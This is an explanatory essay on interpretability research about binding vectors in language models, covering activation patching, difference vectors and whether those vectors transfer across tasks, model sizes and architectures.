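# Whether binding vectors transfer across tasks, model sizes and modalities

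## What is a binding vector, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

In research on language models, binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) study it in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* with passages like this one, in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. Asked which city Bob lives in, a capable model correctly answers Bangkok. To do this, it has to represent which person goes with which country, because a list of the two people and two countries would also fit the opposite arrangement. Psychologists who study perception call this the binding problem. A person looking at a green square and a blue circle, for example, has to see that the square is green and the circle is blue.

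In one proposed solution, the model adds a marker, called a binding vector, to its internal representation of "Bob" and a matching marker to its representation of "Thailand". When asked a question, it looks for the country whose marker matches Bob's. These markers might be general, used wherever the model needs to pair things, or the model might build a different kind for each type of text. Experiments can determine which is true, though the answer depends a good deal on what "general" means.

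The markers must be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Its weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same for every prompt. Training can store in the weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, because that is true in every text. But Bob lives in Thailand only in this passage, and the next prompt may put him in France, so the weights can't record where he lives. They still determine how the model represents a pairing, which is why it makes sense to ask whether it has one way of doing so or several. In the example about Alice and Bob, the model gets the pairing of Bob with Thailand from the activations and the step from Thailand to Bangkok from the weights.

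### The residual stream and activation patching

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that word, and each layer then adds something to it. For the token at position $t$, layer $\ell$ performs the update

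$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer contributes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, so a single vector can hold several kinds of information along different directions. For example, the vector at "Thailand" can represent the country along some directions and its pairing with Bob along others.

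Researchers find out what an activation does by replacing it and watching how the output changes, a method called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some of its activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activations had something to do with the landmark. Information that both prompts share, such as being in English or concerning a location, can't explain the change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment and supports no claim about the model's behaviour on others. If a vector has been measured only on sentences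 about people and capitals, its effect is so far known only for sentences of that kind.

Feng and Steinhardt patch by replacing the activations at one word, across all layers at once, with activations from a different passage. They also freeze the activations at the other words of the passage, which would otherwise change in response. Their experiments therefore show how the model uses a stored pairing to answer a question, but not how it computed the pairing. They also found that the token just after a name carries some of the binding information, so they replace both tokens when they replace an entity.

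### The binding ID hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model gives each pair an abstract index, a binding ID, which does not depend on who or what is in the pair. Alice and France get index 0, and Bob and Thailand get index 1. The activations at each name or country encode it together with its index. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's index.

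Two predictions follow, and patching can test both. One is factorizability, which says that each word's activations hold its content, its index and nothing else that affects the answer. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the activations at "France" with those of the first country in another passage, say Japan. The country changes but the index is still 0, so the model should answer Tokyo for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. The prediction held on CAPITALS, Feng and Steinhardt's task with people and capitals. When they replaced the activations for a name and its country together, the model matched the new name to the new country. When asked about the name they had removed, it did not clearly favor any candidate.

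The other prediction is position independence: if the model matches by index, the apparent position of the activations in the passage should not matter. The models in the study encode position through rotary embeddings, which are applied each time attention compares two tokens and are not part of the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change a word's apparent position without changing its vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. The model's answers hardly changed, though they would have reversed if it had relied on position.

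A country's probability rose slightly as it moved later in the passage. Feng and Steinhardt attribute this to a bias towards recent text rather than to binding. That seems fair, because the later country gained probability whichever person the question named, so the effect doesn't distinguish Alice's country from Bob's. Position independence only rules out lookup by current location. The index itself may still record whether a pair came first or second, and later work such as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a code that does this, called the ordering ID.

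### Binding as addition

So far an index is only an abstraction, and the hypothesis leaves open how a model might combine it with a name. Feng and Steinhardt propose the simplest option, that it adds two vectors. Write $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ for the representation of entity $e$ with index $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for the representation of attribute $a$ with index $k$. Then

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

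The $f$ terms stand for content, such as Bob or Thailand, and the $b$ terms are the binding vectors. Each index has two binding vectors, one for entities and one for attributes, and the formula doesn't require them to be equal. To bind Bob to Thailand, which share the index 1, the model only has to treat $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ as a match.

No experiment can measure $b_E(k)$ by itself. What an experimenter observes is the sum, and one could add any constant vector to every $f_E(e)$, subtract the same constant from every $b_E(k)$, and get exactly the same sums. The split between content and binding is arbitrary up to that constant. Differences do not have this problem. Take one entity with two different indices and subtract, and both the content and the constant drop out:

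$$\Delta_E(k) = \Gamma_E(e,k) - \Gamma_E(e,0) = b_E(k) - b_E(0).$$

The same holds for attributes, with $\Delta_A(k) = b_A(k) - b_A(0)$. These are called difference vectors, and the one for index 0 is zero by definition. In practice, Feng and Steinhardt estimate them using different countries in the two places. They sample many passages, subtract the activations at the first country of one passage from those at the second country of another, and average over 500 samples. Since any country is as likely to come first as second, the countries average out, leaving the systematic difference between second place and first.

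That remainder may include more than binding. For instance, the activations for a second sentence may well reflect that another sentence came before it. Averaging therefore produces only a candidate, and we need an intervention to show that the model uses it for binding.

The test is what Feng and Steinhardt call a mean intervention. They add $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations at France and subtract it from those at Thailand. If the additive formula is right, the activations at France become

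$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \big(b_A(1) - b_A(0)\big) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1),$$

and Thailand ends up with $b_A(0)$ in the same way. The countries keep their content and trade indices. Alice, who still has index 0, should now match Thailand, and the model should place her in Bangkok. Trading the indices of the two people should reverse the answers as well. Doing both at once should cancel out, because Alice and France again share an index, though a different one from before.

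Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment on CAPITALS with two pairs in LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta. They scored each answer against the original passage, so a complete reversal would give an accuracy of zero. They then repeated the interventions with vectors of the same length in random directions.

| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
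|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Trade the countries' indices | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Trade the people's indices | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Trade both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy dropped to almost zero, so with two candidate answers, the model was giving the other person's city nearly every time. If the intervention had only damaged the representations, accuracy would have dropped to around 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Damage is even harder to square with the last row, where the model answers correctly again under twice as much interference.

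The figures come from a calibrated score, not from text the model generates freely. For every question, Feng and Steinhardt compare only the attributes in the passage. To remove the bias towards later countries, they first subtract the median log probability that the model gives to the attribute in each position. The 0.99 therefore describes how well the model separates the two candidates, which is the right quantity for a study of binding but is not the rate at which a user would see a correct reply.

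LLaMA-65b, a larger model, also reasoned from the swapped pairing about as reliably as from the real one. Feng and Steinhardt tested it on a harder version of the task, in which the question adds facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asks what colour someone in the passage likes. Without intervention, the model scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people. Swapping the indices of either the countries or the people lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, close to one minus the original scores. Swapping both restored them to 0.71 and 0.77.

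### The binding subspace

The random vectors in the table show that direction matters, but they are a rather weak control for anything beyond that. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any small set of directions the model might be using, so we can't tell from its failure whether $\Delta(1)$ is one of a few special vectors or one point in a region of usable ones.

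To find out, Feng and Steinhardt mapped part of the space, in the smaller LLaMA-13b to save computation. They began with a passage of two pairs and erased the binding by subtracting $\Delta_E(1)$ and $\Delta_A(1)$ from the second pair. Both people then had index 0, as did both countries, and the model could only guess. Next they tried to restore the distinction with vectors of their own making. From passages with three pairs they had two difference vectors, $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$, and they formed combinations

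$$h(\eta,\nu) = \eta\,\Delta(1) + \nu\,\Delta(2),$$

with the same coefficients $\eta$ and $\nu$ for a person as for that person's country. They gave one pair a fixed combination, varied the other pair's combination over a grid, and recorded the accuracy at every point.

Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two combinations were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. This held for combinations between the measured vectors, beyond them, and even with negative coefficients, so the model could use markers that it may never produce from ordinary text. But in a related test with three pairs, where Feng and Steinhardt again erased the binding first, random vectors left accuracy at 31 per cent, about the one in three expected from guessing.

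Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding vectors lie in a continuous subspace with something like a distance, where the model confuses vectors that are close together and distinguishes those that are far apart. Their evidence covers one two-dimensional slice of that subspace, in one model on one task, so it gives little indication of how many dimensions the whole subspace has. They also guess that attention heads could compare two binding vectors using the quadratic form that scores pairs of tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) pursues this idea in the space where attention heads compare tokens, and recovers binding subspaces there, one for the order of the groups in the text and another for the identity of the queried entity.

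### Three senses of "transfer"

Once binding vectors lie in a subspace, the statement that they transfer can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment.

A binding vector transfers if a vector taken from one setting has the predicted effect in another. To test this, researchers adapt the erasure procedure. They measure difference vectors on a source task, then subtract the target task's own difference vectors from a target passage so that accuracy falls to chance, and add the source's vectors in their place. The source's vectors work in the target if they restore accuracy and zero or random vectors do not. Feng and Steinhardt ran this test within one model and report that binding vectors often pass it.

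However, source vectors could pass this test by restoring the answers even if they lie some distance from the target task's own. The grid experiment shows that any two well-separated points in the subspace can serve as markers, provided that the person and the country receive corresponding ones. A stricter test would put source vectors on the countries alone and leave the people with the target task's markers. The model would then have to match France to Bob using a vector from the source task, and the answers would reverse only if that vector were close to the one the target task uses.

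A shared subspace is the weaker claim that two settings use the same directions for binding, perhaps with different points along them. Here one estimates a subspace separately in each setting and compares the two. If the columns of a matrix $U$ form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, any activation splits into a part inside it and a part outside it:

$$h = UU^{\top}h + (I - UU^{\top})h.$$

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses this decomposition for a different kind of representation and measures how far subspaces from different training data overlap. Two subspaces can coincide even if the model uses neither for binding, so the comparison also needs an intervention. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses such an intervention and finds that patching along two directions of a binding subspace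 changes the attribute that the model predicts. The predictions fall into a grid of cells, one for each combination of entity and relation. To test whether two kinds of text share a binding subspace, one would find the directions on one kind and patch along them in the other.

The weakest claim is that two systems bind by an analogous mechanism, which does not require their vectors to be interchangeable. Researchers test this by repeating the whole procedure in the second system with vectors measured there. For example, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained two small networks from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs followed by a query. One was a transformer, and the other was a multilayer perceptron with no attention, which flattens the entire sequence into a single vector. Swapping the binding IDs flipped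 the answer in 100 per cent of trials in both networks.

The perceptron does not keep a separate stream for each token, so it is unclear what moving a vector from one network to the other would mean. Li and Webb say they do not know how the perceptron implements the scheme, and networks that behave similarly under a swap can work quite differently inside. Training on the task does not guarantee the scheme either, since the swap flipped only 23 per cent of answers when the vocabulary had just five tokens.

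Models of different sizes raise a milder form of the same difficulty. A difference vector has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, so if two models' streams differ in width, a vector from one cannot be added to the activations of the other, and the angle between their vectors cannot be measured. Equal width would not help much. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning that two separately trained models could share. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that trained streams do favour their coordinate axes to some degree, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm. But even if two models both favour their axes, there is no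 reason to expect the same axis to represent the same thing in each.

A comparison across models thus needs a translation first. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit affine maps between the residual streams of models of different sizes and use them to carry over probes and steering vectors, which are directions for detecting a feature or for pushing a model towards it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, do something similar for truthfulness and sentiment. They run two models on the same neutral text and fit

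$$h_B \approx M h_A + c.$$

A difference vector is a displacement, so the offset $c$ cancels and the vector $\Delta$ in model A becomes $M\Delta$ in model B. If a binding vector still worked after being mapped this way, that would be evidence that both models encode binding along directions that the map aligns. It would not mean that the two representations are identical, a limit that Sadeghi and Becker state for their own transfers, and the success would be partly due to the map.

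## Do binding vectors taken from one task work in another?

Binding vectors taken from one task often work in another, at least within one model. Feng and Steinhardt measured difference vectors on sentences about food and on sentences about coloured shapes, inserted them into passages about people and capitals, and found that LLaMA-30b still matched most people to the right city. They claim in the abstract that binding vectors "often transfer across tasks", and later suggest that the model may reserve a subspace for binding, whatever the task. Their single experiment, with one model and one target task, is good evidence that the vectors transfer but weaker evidence for a reserved subspace.

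### The procedure

The target task is CAPITALS with three pairs. A passage might place Alice in the capital of France, Bob in the capital of Thailand and Carol in the capital of Japan, so guessing is right one time in three. For the second and third pairs, Feng and Steinhardt subtract the target's difference vectors, which lowers accuracy to about chance. In their place, they add the difference vectors from a source task, such as the one about food, and then ask about each person in turn.

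For Bob, who starts with index 1, the activations go through three stages:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{original:}\quad & f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E^{\text{tar}}(1)\\
\text{after subtracting } \Delta_E^{\text{tar}}(1)\text{:}\quad & f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E^{\text{tar}}(0)\\
\text{after adding } \Delta_E^{\text{src}}(1)\text{:}\quad & f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E^{\text{tar}}(0) + \big[b_E^{\text{src}}(1) - b_E^{\text{src}}(0)\big]
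\end{aligned}
$$

Thailand goes through the same stages with attribute vectors. Alice and France need no change, because the difference vectors for index 0 are zero.

The last line shows that Bob gets the target's binding vector for index 0 plus the source's step from index 0 to index 1, rather than the source's binding vector itself. Suppose the source's binding vectors all differ from the target's by the same constant vector $c$, so that $b_E^{\text{src}}(k) = b_E^{\text{tar}}(k) + c$. The constant cancels inside the brackets, and Bob ends up with exactly $b_E^{\text{tar}}(1)$. So the experiment compares only the steps between binding vectors in each task and can't detect a constant offset between the two tasks.

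### The five tasks

All the prompts open with the same instruction to answer briefly from the context, followed by the passage and the question. The examples below use invented content and two pairs for brevity.

| Task | Passage | Question | Change from CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Carol lives in the capital city of Italy. Bob lives in the capital city of Japan. | Which city does Bob live in? | – |
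| PARALLEL | Carol and Bob live in the capital cities of Italy and Japan respectively. | Which city does Bob live in? | All the people come before all the countries |
| FRUITS | Carol likes eating the apple. Bob likes eating the pear. | What food does Bob like? | The attributes are foods |
| SHAPES | The square is green. The circle is blue. | Which shape is colored blue? | The entities are colours and the attributes are shapes |
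| BIOS | About Carol: she treats patients at a city clinic. About Bob: he teaches chemistry to teenagers. | What occupation does Bob have? | The attributes are descriptions, usually a sentence long |

In CAPITALS, a person and the matching country always share a sentence, so a marker might mean only "in the second sentence". PARALLEL avoids this problem by putting everything in one sentence, so the model has to pair the names with the countries in some other way.

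SHAPES differs from CAPITALS in more than topic. Its question names a colour and asks for a shape, so the colour is the entity and the shape is the attribute to be retrieved, even though the colour is an adjective and the shape is a noun. Each sentence in SHAPES also puts the attribute before the entity, whereas in CAPITALS the person comes before the country.

### Accuracy with each source

Feng and Steinhardt give an accuracy and a mean log probability for each source. The accuracies are calibrated in the same way as those for the mean interventions. The third column below expresses each accuracy as a share of the gain over chance that CAPITALS vectors achieve:

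$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.33}{0.88 - 0.33}.$$

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | Share recovered | Mean log probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | 0.88 | 100% | −1.01 |
| PARALLEL | 0.87 | 98% | −1.07 |
| FRUITS | 0.80 | 85% | −1.21 |
| SHAPES | 0.71 | 69% | −1.18 |
| BIOS | 0.47 | 25% | −1.64 |
| Zero vector | 0.30 | none | −1.86 |
| Random vector | 0.31 | none | −2.15 |

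When CAPITALS is its own source, the experimenter subtracts a vector and then adds it back, so the two steps cancel, apart from any sampling error if the estimates come from different passages. The 0.88 is therefore in effect the unmodified model's accuracy on three pairs, and vectors from PARALLEL restore nearly all of it.

Small gaps in the table could easily be due to chance. Feng and Steinhardt test on 100 passages and ask about every person in each, which gives 300 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be two to three percentage points. The difference between CAPITALS and PARALLEL is well within that, but the shortfalls for FRUITS and SHAPES are probably real.

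Differences in vocabulary could explain the shortfalls, but three tasks that differ in several ways at once are too few to establish this. Accuracy falls from PARALLEL, which uses the same names and countries as CAPITALS, to FRUITS, which shares only the names, to SHAPES, which shares neither. However, SHAPES does slightly better than FRUITS on log probability. SHAPES vectors could also point in the right directions but be too short. In the grid experiment, LLaMA-13b confused markers that lie close together, so a source with short difference vectors would do badly even if it used the same directions as the target.

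The two baselines have nearly the same accuracy but differ in log probability. Converted back from logs, the typical probability of the right city is about 36 per cent in the unmodified model, 16 per cent with zero vectors and 12 per cent with random ones. Random vectors therefore seem to do some damage besides failing to restore the binding. Vectors from FRUITS and SHAPES are presumably also foreign to the passage, yet they raise the probability to about 30 per cent.

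### Why BIOS is a poor test

The weak result for BIOS could mean that the model binds biographies differently, or only that the vectors were measured at too few of a biography's tokens. A country in CAPITALS is a single token, so there is one obvious place to measure its attribute vector, but a biography has many tokens. Feng and Steinhardt ran into this problem within BIOS, where replacing the activations at a name had the predicted effect and replacing those at a biography did not. They note that they replaced only the biography's first token. A difference vector from that token may well miss most of whatever marks the biography as Bob's.

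Feng and Steinhardt also note that inferring someone's occupation is much harder than the other tasks. That difficulty would lower the model's accuracy on BIOS, but it can't explain why BIOS vectors work poorly in CAPITALS. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activations in a passage don't depend on the question that comes after it. The difference vectors come from the passage alone, so measuring them doesn't require the model to infer an occupation.

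The attribute vector is the more likely cause of the problem, though it can't lack binding information entirely. If it did, all three countries would keep index 0, and the model could not choose among them, however good the vectors on the people were. An accuracy of 0.47 is clearly above chance, so the first token of a biography seems to carry a little of the marker. Beyond that, BIOS provides little evidence about whether binding vectors are general.

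### A common mechanism is a weaker finding than transfer

A model could use binding vectors in every task and still have a separate set for each. Feng and Steinhardt address the simpler question, whether the mechanism occurs in other tasks at all, by measuring vectors on a task and intervening on that same task. With three pairs, they rotate the indices instead of trading two of them. They add

$$\Delta_E(\pi(k)) - \Delta_E(k)$$

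to the activations of entity $k$, where $\pi$ turns 0 into 1, 1 into 2 and 2 into 0. The first person should then match the second country, the second person the third, and the third person the first. Rotating the countries' indices should shift the answers in the opposite direction. The answers moved as predicted on most tasks, and more reliably in larger models. Even so, a multiple-choice format in which the model uses a different method shows that the mechanism is not universal.

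The favourite-colour experiment on LLaMA-65b, which Feng and Steinhardt call one-hop, belongs with these results. Substituting activations, shifting their apparent positions and swapping indices all had the predicted effects in that experiment.

But the one-hop passages follow the CAPITALS template exactly, and only the question is new. Since the question comes after the passage, the same passage produces the same activations, and therefore the same difference vectors, in both tasks. The experiment shows that the model can use one set of markers to answer two kinds of question, but not whether two kinds of passage produce the same markers.

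Feng and Steinhardt also extend the method to statements with three terms: a name, a country and a hobby. In the full problem, Carol from Italy likes arts, Samuel from Italy likes swimming, Carol from Japan likes hunting and Samuel from Japan likes sketching. The model needs both the name and the country to find the hobby.

For the interventions, Feng and Steinhardt hold one term fixed, ask about the second and have the model supply the third. With the country fixed, for example, the passage has only two statements, one about Carol from Italy and one about Samuel from Italy. There are six ways to assign the three roles and two questions for each, and without intervention the model scored 1.00 on all twelve. Swapping either set of indices lowered the score to between 0.00 and 0.03, and swapping both brought it back to 0.99 or 1.00. They attribute the near-perfect scores to the model only having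 to copy a word from the passage, whereas CAPITALS also requires it to recall a capital.

These numbers are cleaner than any in the transfer table, but they come from an easier problem. Holding one term fixed reduces the problem to two pairs, because a country that appears in both statements can't help to tell them apart. The experiment shows that the mechanism works whichever of the three terms is the entity and whichever is the attribute. It doesn't show how the model handles the four-statement passage, and it doesn't exchange vectors with another task.

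### What the transfer experiment leaves open

The five tasks give 25 combinations of source and target, but the transfer table covers only the five with CAPITALS as the target. Transfer may not work equally well in both directions. If one task has longer difference vectors than another, its markers would stay well separated in the second task's passages, but the second task's shorter vectors might leave markers too close together in the first task's passages. The table also doesn't cover other models.

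The tasks also share an opening instruction and a list format. A difference vector compares two places that both come after the instruction, so anything the instruction adds equally to both cancels out, which limits its direct effect. It could still have an indirect effect, because it indicates that a question will follow, and the model might attach markers of this kind only in that case. Every task also lists its pairs in some order, so vectors that encoded only a pair's position in the list could transfer too.

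The baselines could also be stronger. Zero and random vectors show that an arbitrary change won't restore the answers, but a more informative control would mismatch the source's real vectors. Bob would get the source's vector for index 1, Thailand the one for index 2 and Japan the one for index 1. If the model treats the source's vectors as markers, it should now place Bob in Tokyo. Producing this predicted wrong answer would be more convincing than restoring the right one, because it would rule out that the source vectors merely help the model recover a trace of the original pairing that the subtraction failed to remove.

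### Pairs that work and vectors that match

Feng and Steinhardt take both the entity vectors and the attribute vectors from the same source task, so the pairs can work in the target task even if the individual vectors differ from the target's own. Even a complete table of transfers would therefore not show whether the tasks use the same vectors.

To see how, suppose in an invented example that markers are points on a plane, that a person and the matching country share a point, and that the model chooses the country whose point is nearest to the person's.

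| Index | Pair | Target task | Source X | Source Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice, France | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Bob, Thailand | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | Carol, Japan | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |

X uses the target's points in the opposite order, so its marker for index 1 is the target's marker for index 2. X still appears to transfer perfectly if we give its markers to both the people and the countries, as in the real experiment. Bob and Thailand are then both at (0, 4), Carol and Japan are both at (4, 0), and every answer is right.

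The difference appears when the people keep the target's markers and only the countries receive X's. Bob and Japan are then both at (4, 0), and Carol and Thailand are both at (0, 4), so the model gets Alice right and the other two wrong. With Y's markers on the countries instead, the model gets all three right. Bob at (4, 0) is about 1.4 units from Thailand at (3, 1) and at least 4 from the other two countries, and Carol is just as close to Japan. Y passes although neither of its nonzero markers equals the target's, so even this test shows only that two sets of vectors correspond closely.

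Accuracy in the mixed test with X is one in three, the same as guessing. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a consistent rearrangement from guessing, so the test has to record which country the model picks for each person.

### Mixing vectors from two sources

The more general version takes entity vectors from one task and attribute vectors from another. After erasing the target's binding, one would set

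$$\text{entity } k:\; f_E(e) + b_E^{\text{tar}}(0) + \Delta_E^{X}(k), \qquad \text{attribute } k:\; f_A(a) + b_A^{\text{tar}}(0) + \Delta_A^{Y}(k),$$

with FRUITS as $X$ and SHAPES as $Y$, say. The people in a CAPITALS passage would carry markers from sentences about food, the countries would carry markers from sentences about coloured shapes, and the model could answer correctly only if the two fit together. Success would be much stronger evidence for a common code than anything in the transfer table, because no single task would have supplied a ready-made set of pairs.

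Four of the tasks have one-word attributes. With CAPITALS as the target, they allow sixteen combinations of entity source and attribute source, and Feng and Steinhardt report the four in which both sources are the same. The other twelve would show whether the tasks use the same markers or have different codes that each work when both sources are the same. If FRUITS and SHAPES each restored accuracy as the source of both entities and attributes, but failed when one supplied the entities and the other the attributes, they would be in the same position as the target and source X.

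Mixing would also make BIOS useful. Its entities are ordinary one-word names, and replacing their activations works as expected, so the problem seems to be the biographies. A test could apply BIOS vectors to the people and CAPITALS vectors to the countries. If accuracy then rose well above 0.47, the measurement would be at fault for the low score. If it stayed low, the names in BIOS would probably carry different markers from those in CAPITALS.

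Much of the method for a test that mixes vectors from two tasks already exists. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses a task about objects in boxes and works with queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. The researchers define binding directions as differences between the average queries, or average keys, for two binding IDs. They shift the query, the keys or both, and can apply the key shift at the box, the object or both. If the query and keys shift together, the two shifts should cancel and leave attention where it was. All the directions come from one task. A mixed-source test would take the query shift from a second task and check whether the shifts still cancel.

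### Later evidence

No later study appears to have repeated the transfer experiment, and nobody seems to have published a table of results from exchanging binding vectors among several tasks. Most later work shows that a mechanism recurs. For example, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds a consistent combination of retrieval methods across nine models and ten binding tasks, which could be true even if each task has its own vectors.

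Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) come a little closer to testing transfer in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They use six sets of passages with seven pairs each, one about objects in boxes and five about people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things. In Llama2-7B, moving the activations a small step along one direction changes the answer from the first pair's object to the second's, and larger steps change it to objects from later pairs. The same layer and step size work for all six sets, so the codes may have a similar scale. But they compute the direction separately for each relation and apply it only to passages with that relation, so they don't test whether the direction for selling would work for pushing.

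Li and Webb, who train small networks from scratch, measure vectors on some prompts and insert them into others made of new tokens, which tests transfer to new content within one task. Their results offer a possible reason why a general marker would form. Swapping the binding IDs flipped every answer when any token could be an entity or an attribute during training, but only 44 per cent of answers when each token could play just one of those roles. Ordinary text uses many words in both roles, which may have led LLaMA to form markers that don't depend on the kind of word, though its training data was far messier than these sequences.

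*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, by the same three researchers as the study of boxes, has the closest thing to a cross-task table. Its passages cover five domains: countries where products are made or sold, cities, jobs, objects and relationships between people. Each passage has three entities with four attributes apiece. For each domain, the researchers fit a linear map from the activations at an attribute to the indices of its entity and its relation. They then apply the map from one domain to the activations from another. Because this measures decoding, it shows whether the information is present in the same directions, but not whether the model would use a vector moved from one task to another.

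This worked better for some pairs of domains than for others in both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the researchers conclude that a single global subspace is the less likely explanation. The result may still be compatible with the successful transfers in LLaMA-30b, because offsets lower the decoding score but are removed by difference vectors. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. If a map from another domain predicts 3, 4 and 5 for entities whose indices are 1, 2 and 3, the order and spacing are exactly right, but $R^2$ is −5.

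The researchers found that adding a translation vector to one domain's activations before decoding them with another domain's map improved the scores. Random vectors did worse, as did a matrix fitted to convert one domain's activations into the other's.

This is weaker evidence for a common code than it sounds, because they compute a separate translation for every combination of entity and relation index:

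$$\Delta_{c_2 \to c_1}^{(e,r)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{c_1}^{(e,r)} - h_{c_2}^{(e,r)}\big].$$

Choosing the right translation requires already knowing the indices that the map is supposed to predict. Adding the translation moves the average activation for those indices in domain $c_2$ onto the corresponding average in $c_1$, where the map works well, so decoding would improve somewhat even if the two domains had unrelated codes. The researchers acknowledge that the translation vectors may contain index information, and in some cases decoding the translation vector alone works better than decoding the untranslated activations. A fairer test would use one translation for all the indices in a domain. If that restored decoding, the domains would differ by a constant offset and the steps between their markers would be the same, as transfer by difference vectors requires.

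## What information do the shared vectors carry?

In short lists, binding vectors seem mainly to record order. If Bob and Thailand are the second pair in a list, the vector on each means something like "second", and the model matches Bob to the country in the same position. In longer lists, the model also relies on which words are in the pair, and the vectors that researchers have moved between tasks can't represent that information.

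All the tasks list their pairs in order, so vectors that encode only a pair's position (first, second, third) would work in any of them. If that is all the vectors encode, successful transfer would mean that the model numbers list items the same way in each task. This is a narrower finding than the model having a general code for which things belong together.

### What averaging leaves in a difference vector

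Feng and Steinhardt measure the vectors by averaging over many passages with different people and countries, so the result depends only on the index.

A model could also bind Thailand to Bob by copying Bob's name into the activations at "Thailand". Averaging would remove the copied name, because Bob is as likely to appear in one place as in another. It would also remove markers that were different in every passage. Since the difference vectors reversed the answers on CAPITALS, LLaMA-30b must use much the same marker for the second pair in every passage.

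LLaMA-30b also seems to have made little use of copied names in those passages. Feng and Steinhardt replaced France's activations with Japan's from another passage. Any name copied into Japan's activations would have been the wrong one, yet the model still assigned Japan to Alice. With three pairs, subtracting the difference vectors lowered accuracy to chance, although it would have left copied names in place.

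None of this shows that the markers form a scale. "Second" could be an arbitrary label, no closer to "third" than to "seventh".

### The ordering subspace

Dai and colleagues provide evidence for a scale. In their step experiment, they move Llama2-7B's answer from the first pair's object to those of later pairs, using a direction they found without giving the method any information about order. A typical passage begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and continues to seven pairs, followed by the prompt "Box Z contains the". The boxes are the entities and the objects are the attributes.

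They take the activations at the box's label in the question and stack them as the rows of a matrix $M$. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most. It factors the matrix as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

and the first two columns of $V$ span what they call the ordering subspace. When they plot the activations in this plane, boxes with the same place in the list cluster together, whatever their labels. In the middle layers, the clusters line up from first to last. Layer 8 of 32 gives one of the clearest pictures, while the points are tangled in early and late layers.

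The prompts follow one template, so position in the list is one of the few things that vary systematically, and the main direction unsurprisingly reflects it. But two other dimensionality reduction methods give similar results, and the pattern also appears in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code.

To see whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues edit the activation $x$ of the first box in the question:

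$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v).$$

Here $B$ projects onto the ordering subspace, $v$ is the size of a step, $\beta$ is the number of steps from 0 to 6, and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. One of their examples gives these answers for Box Z:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

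The one error arises because each place covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can end in the same range as the previous one or skip a range. Averaged over the dataset, each object gets its largest boost at roughly the number of steps that matches its place. The answer passes through second and third on its way from first to fourth, as expected if the markers form a scale.

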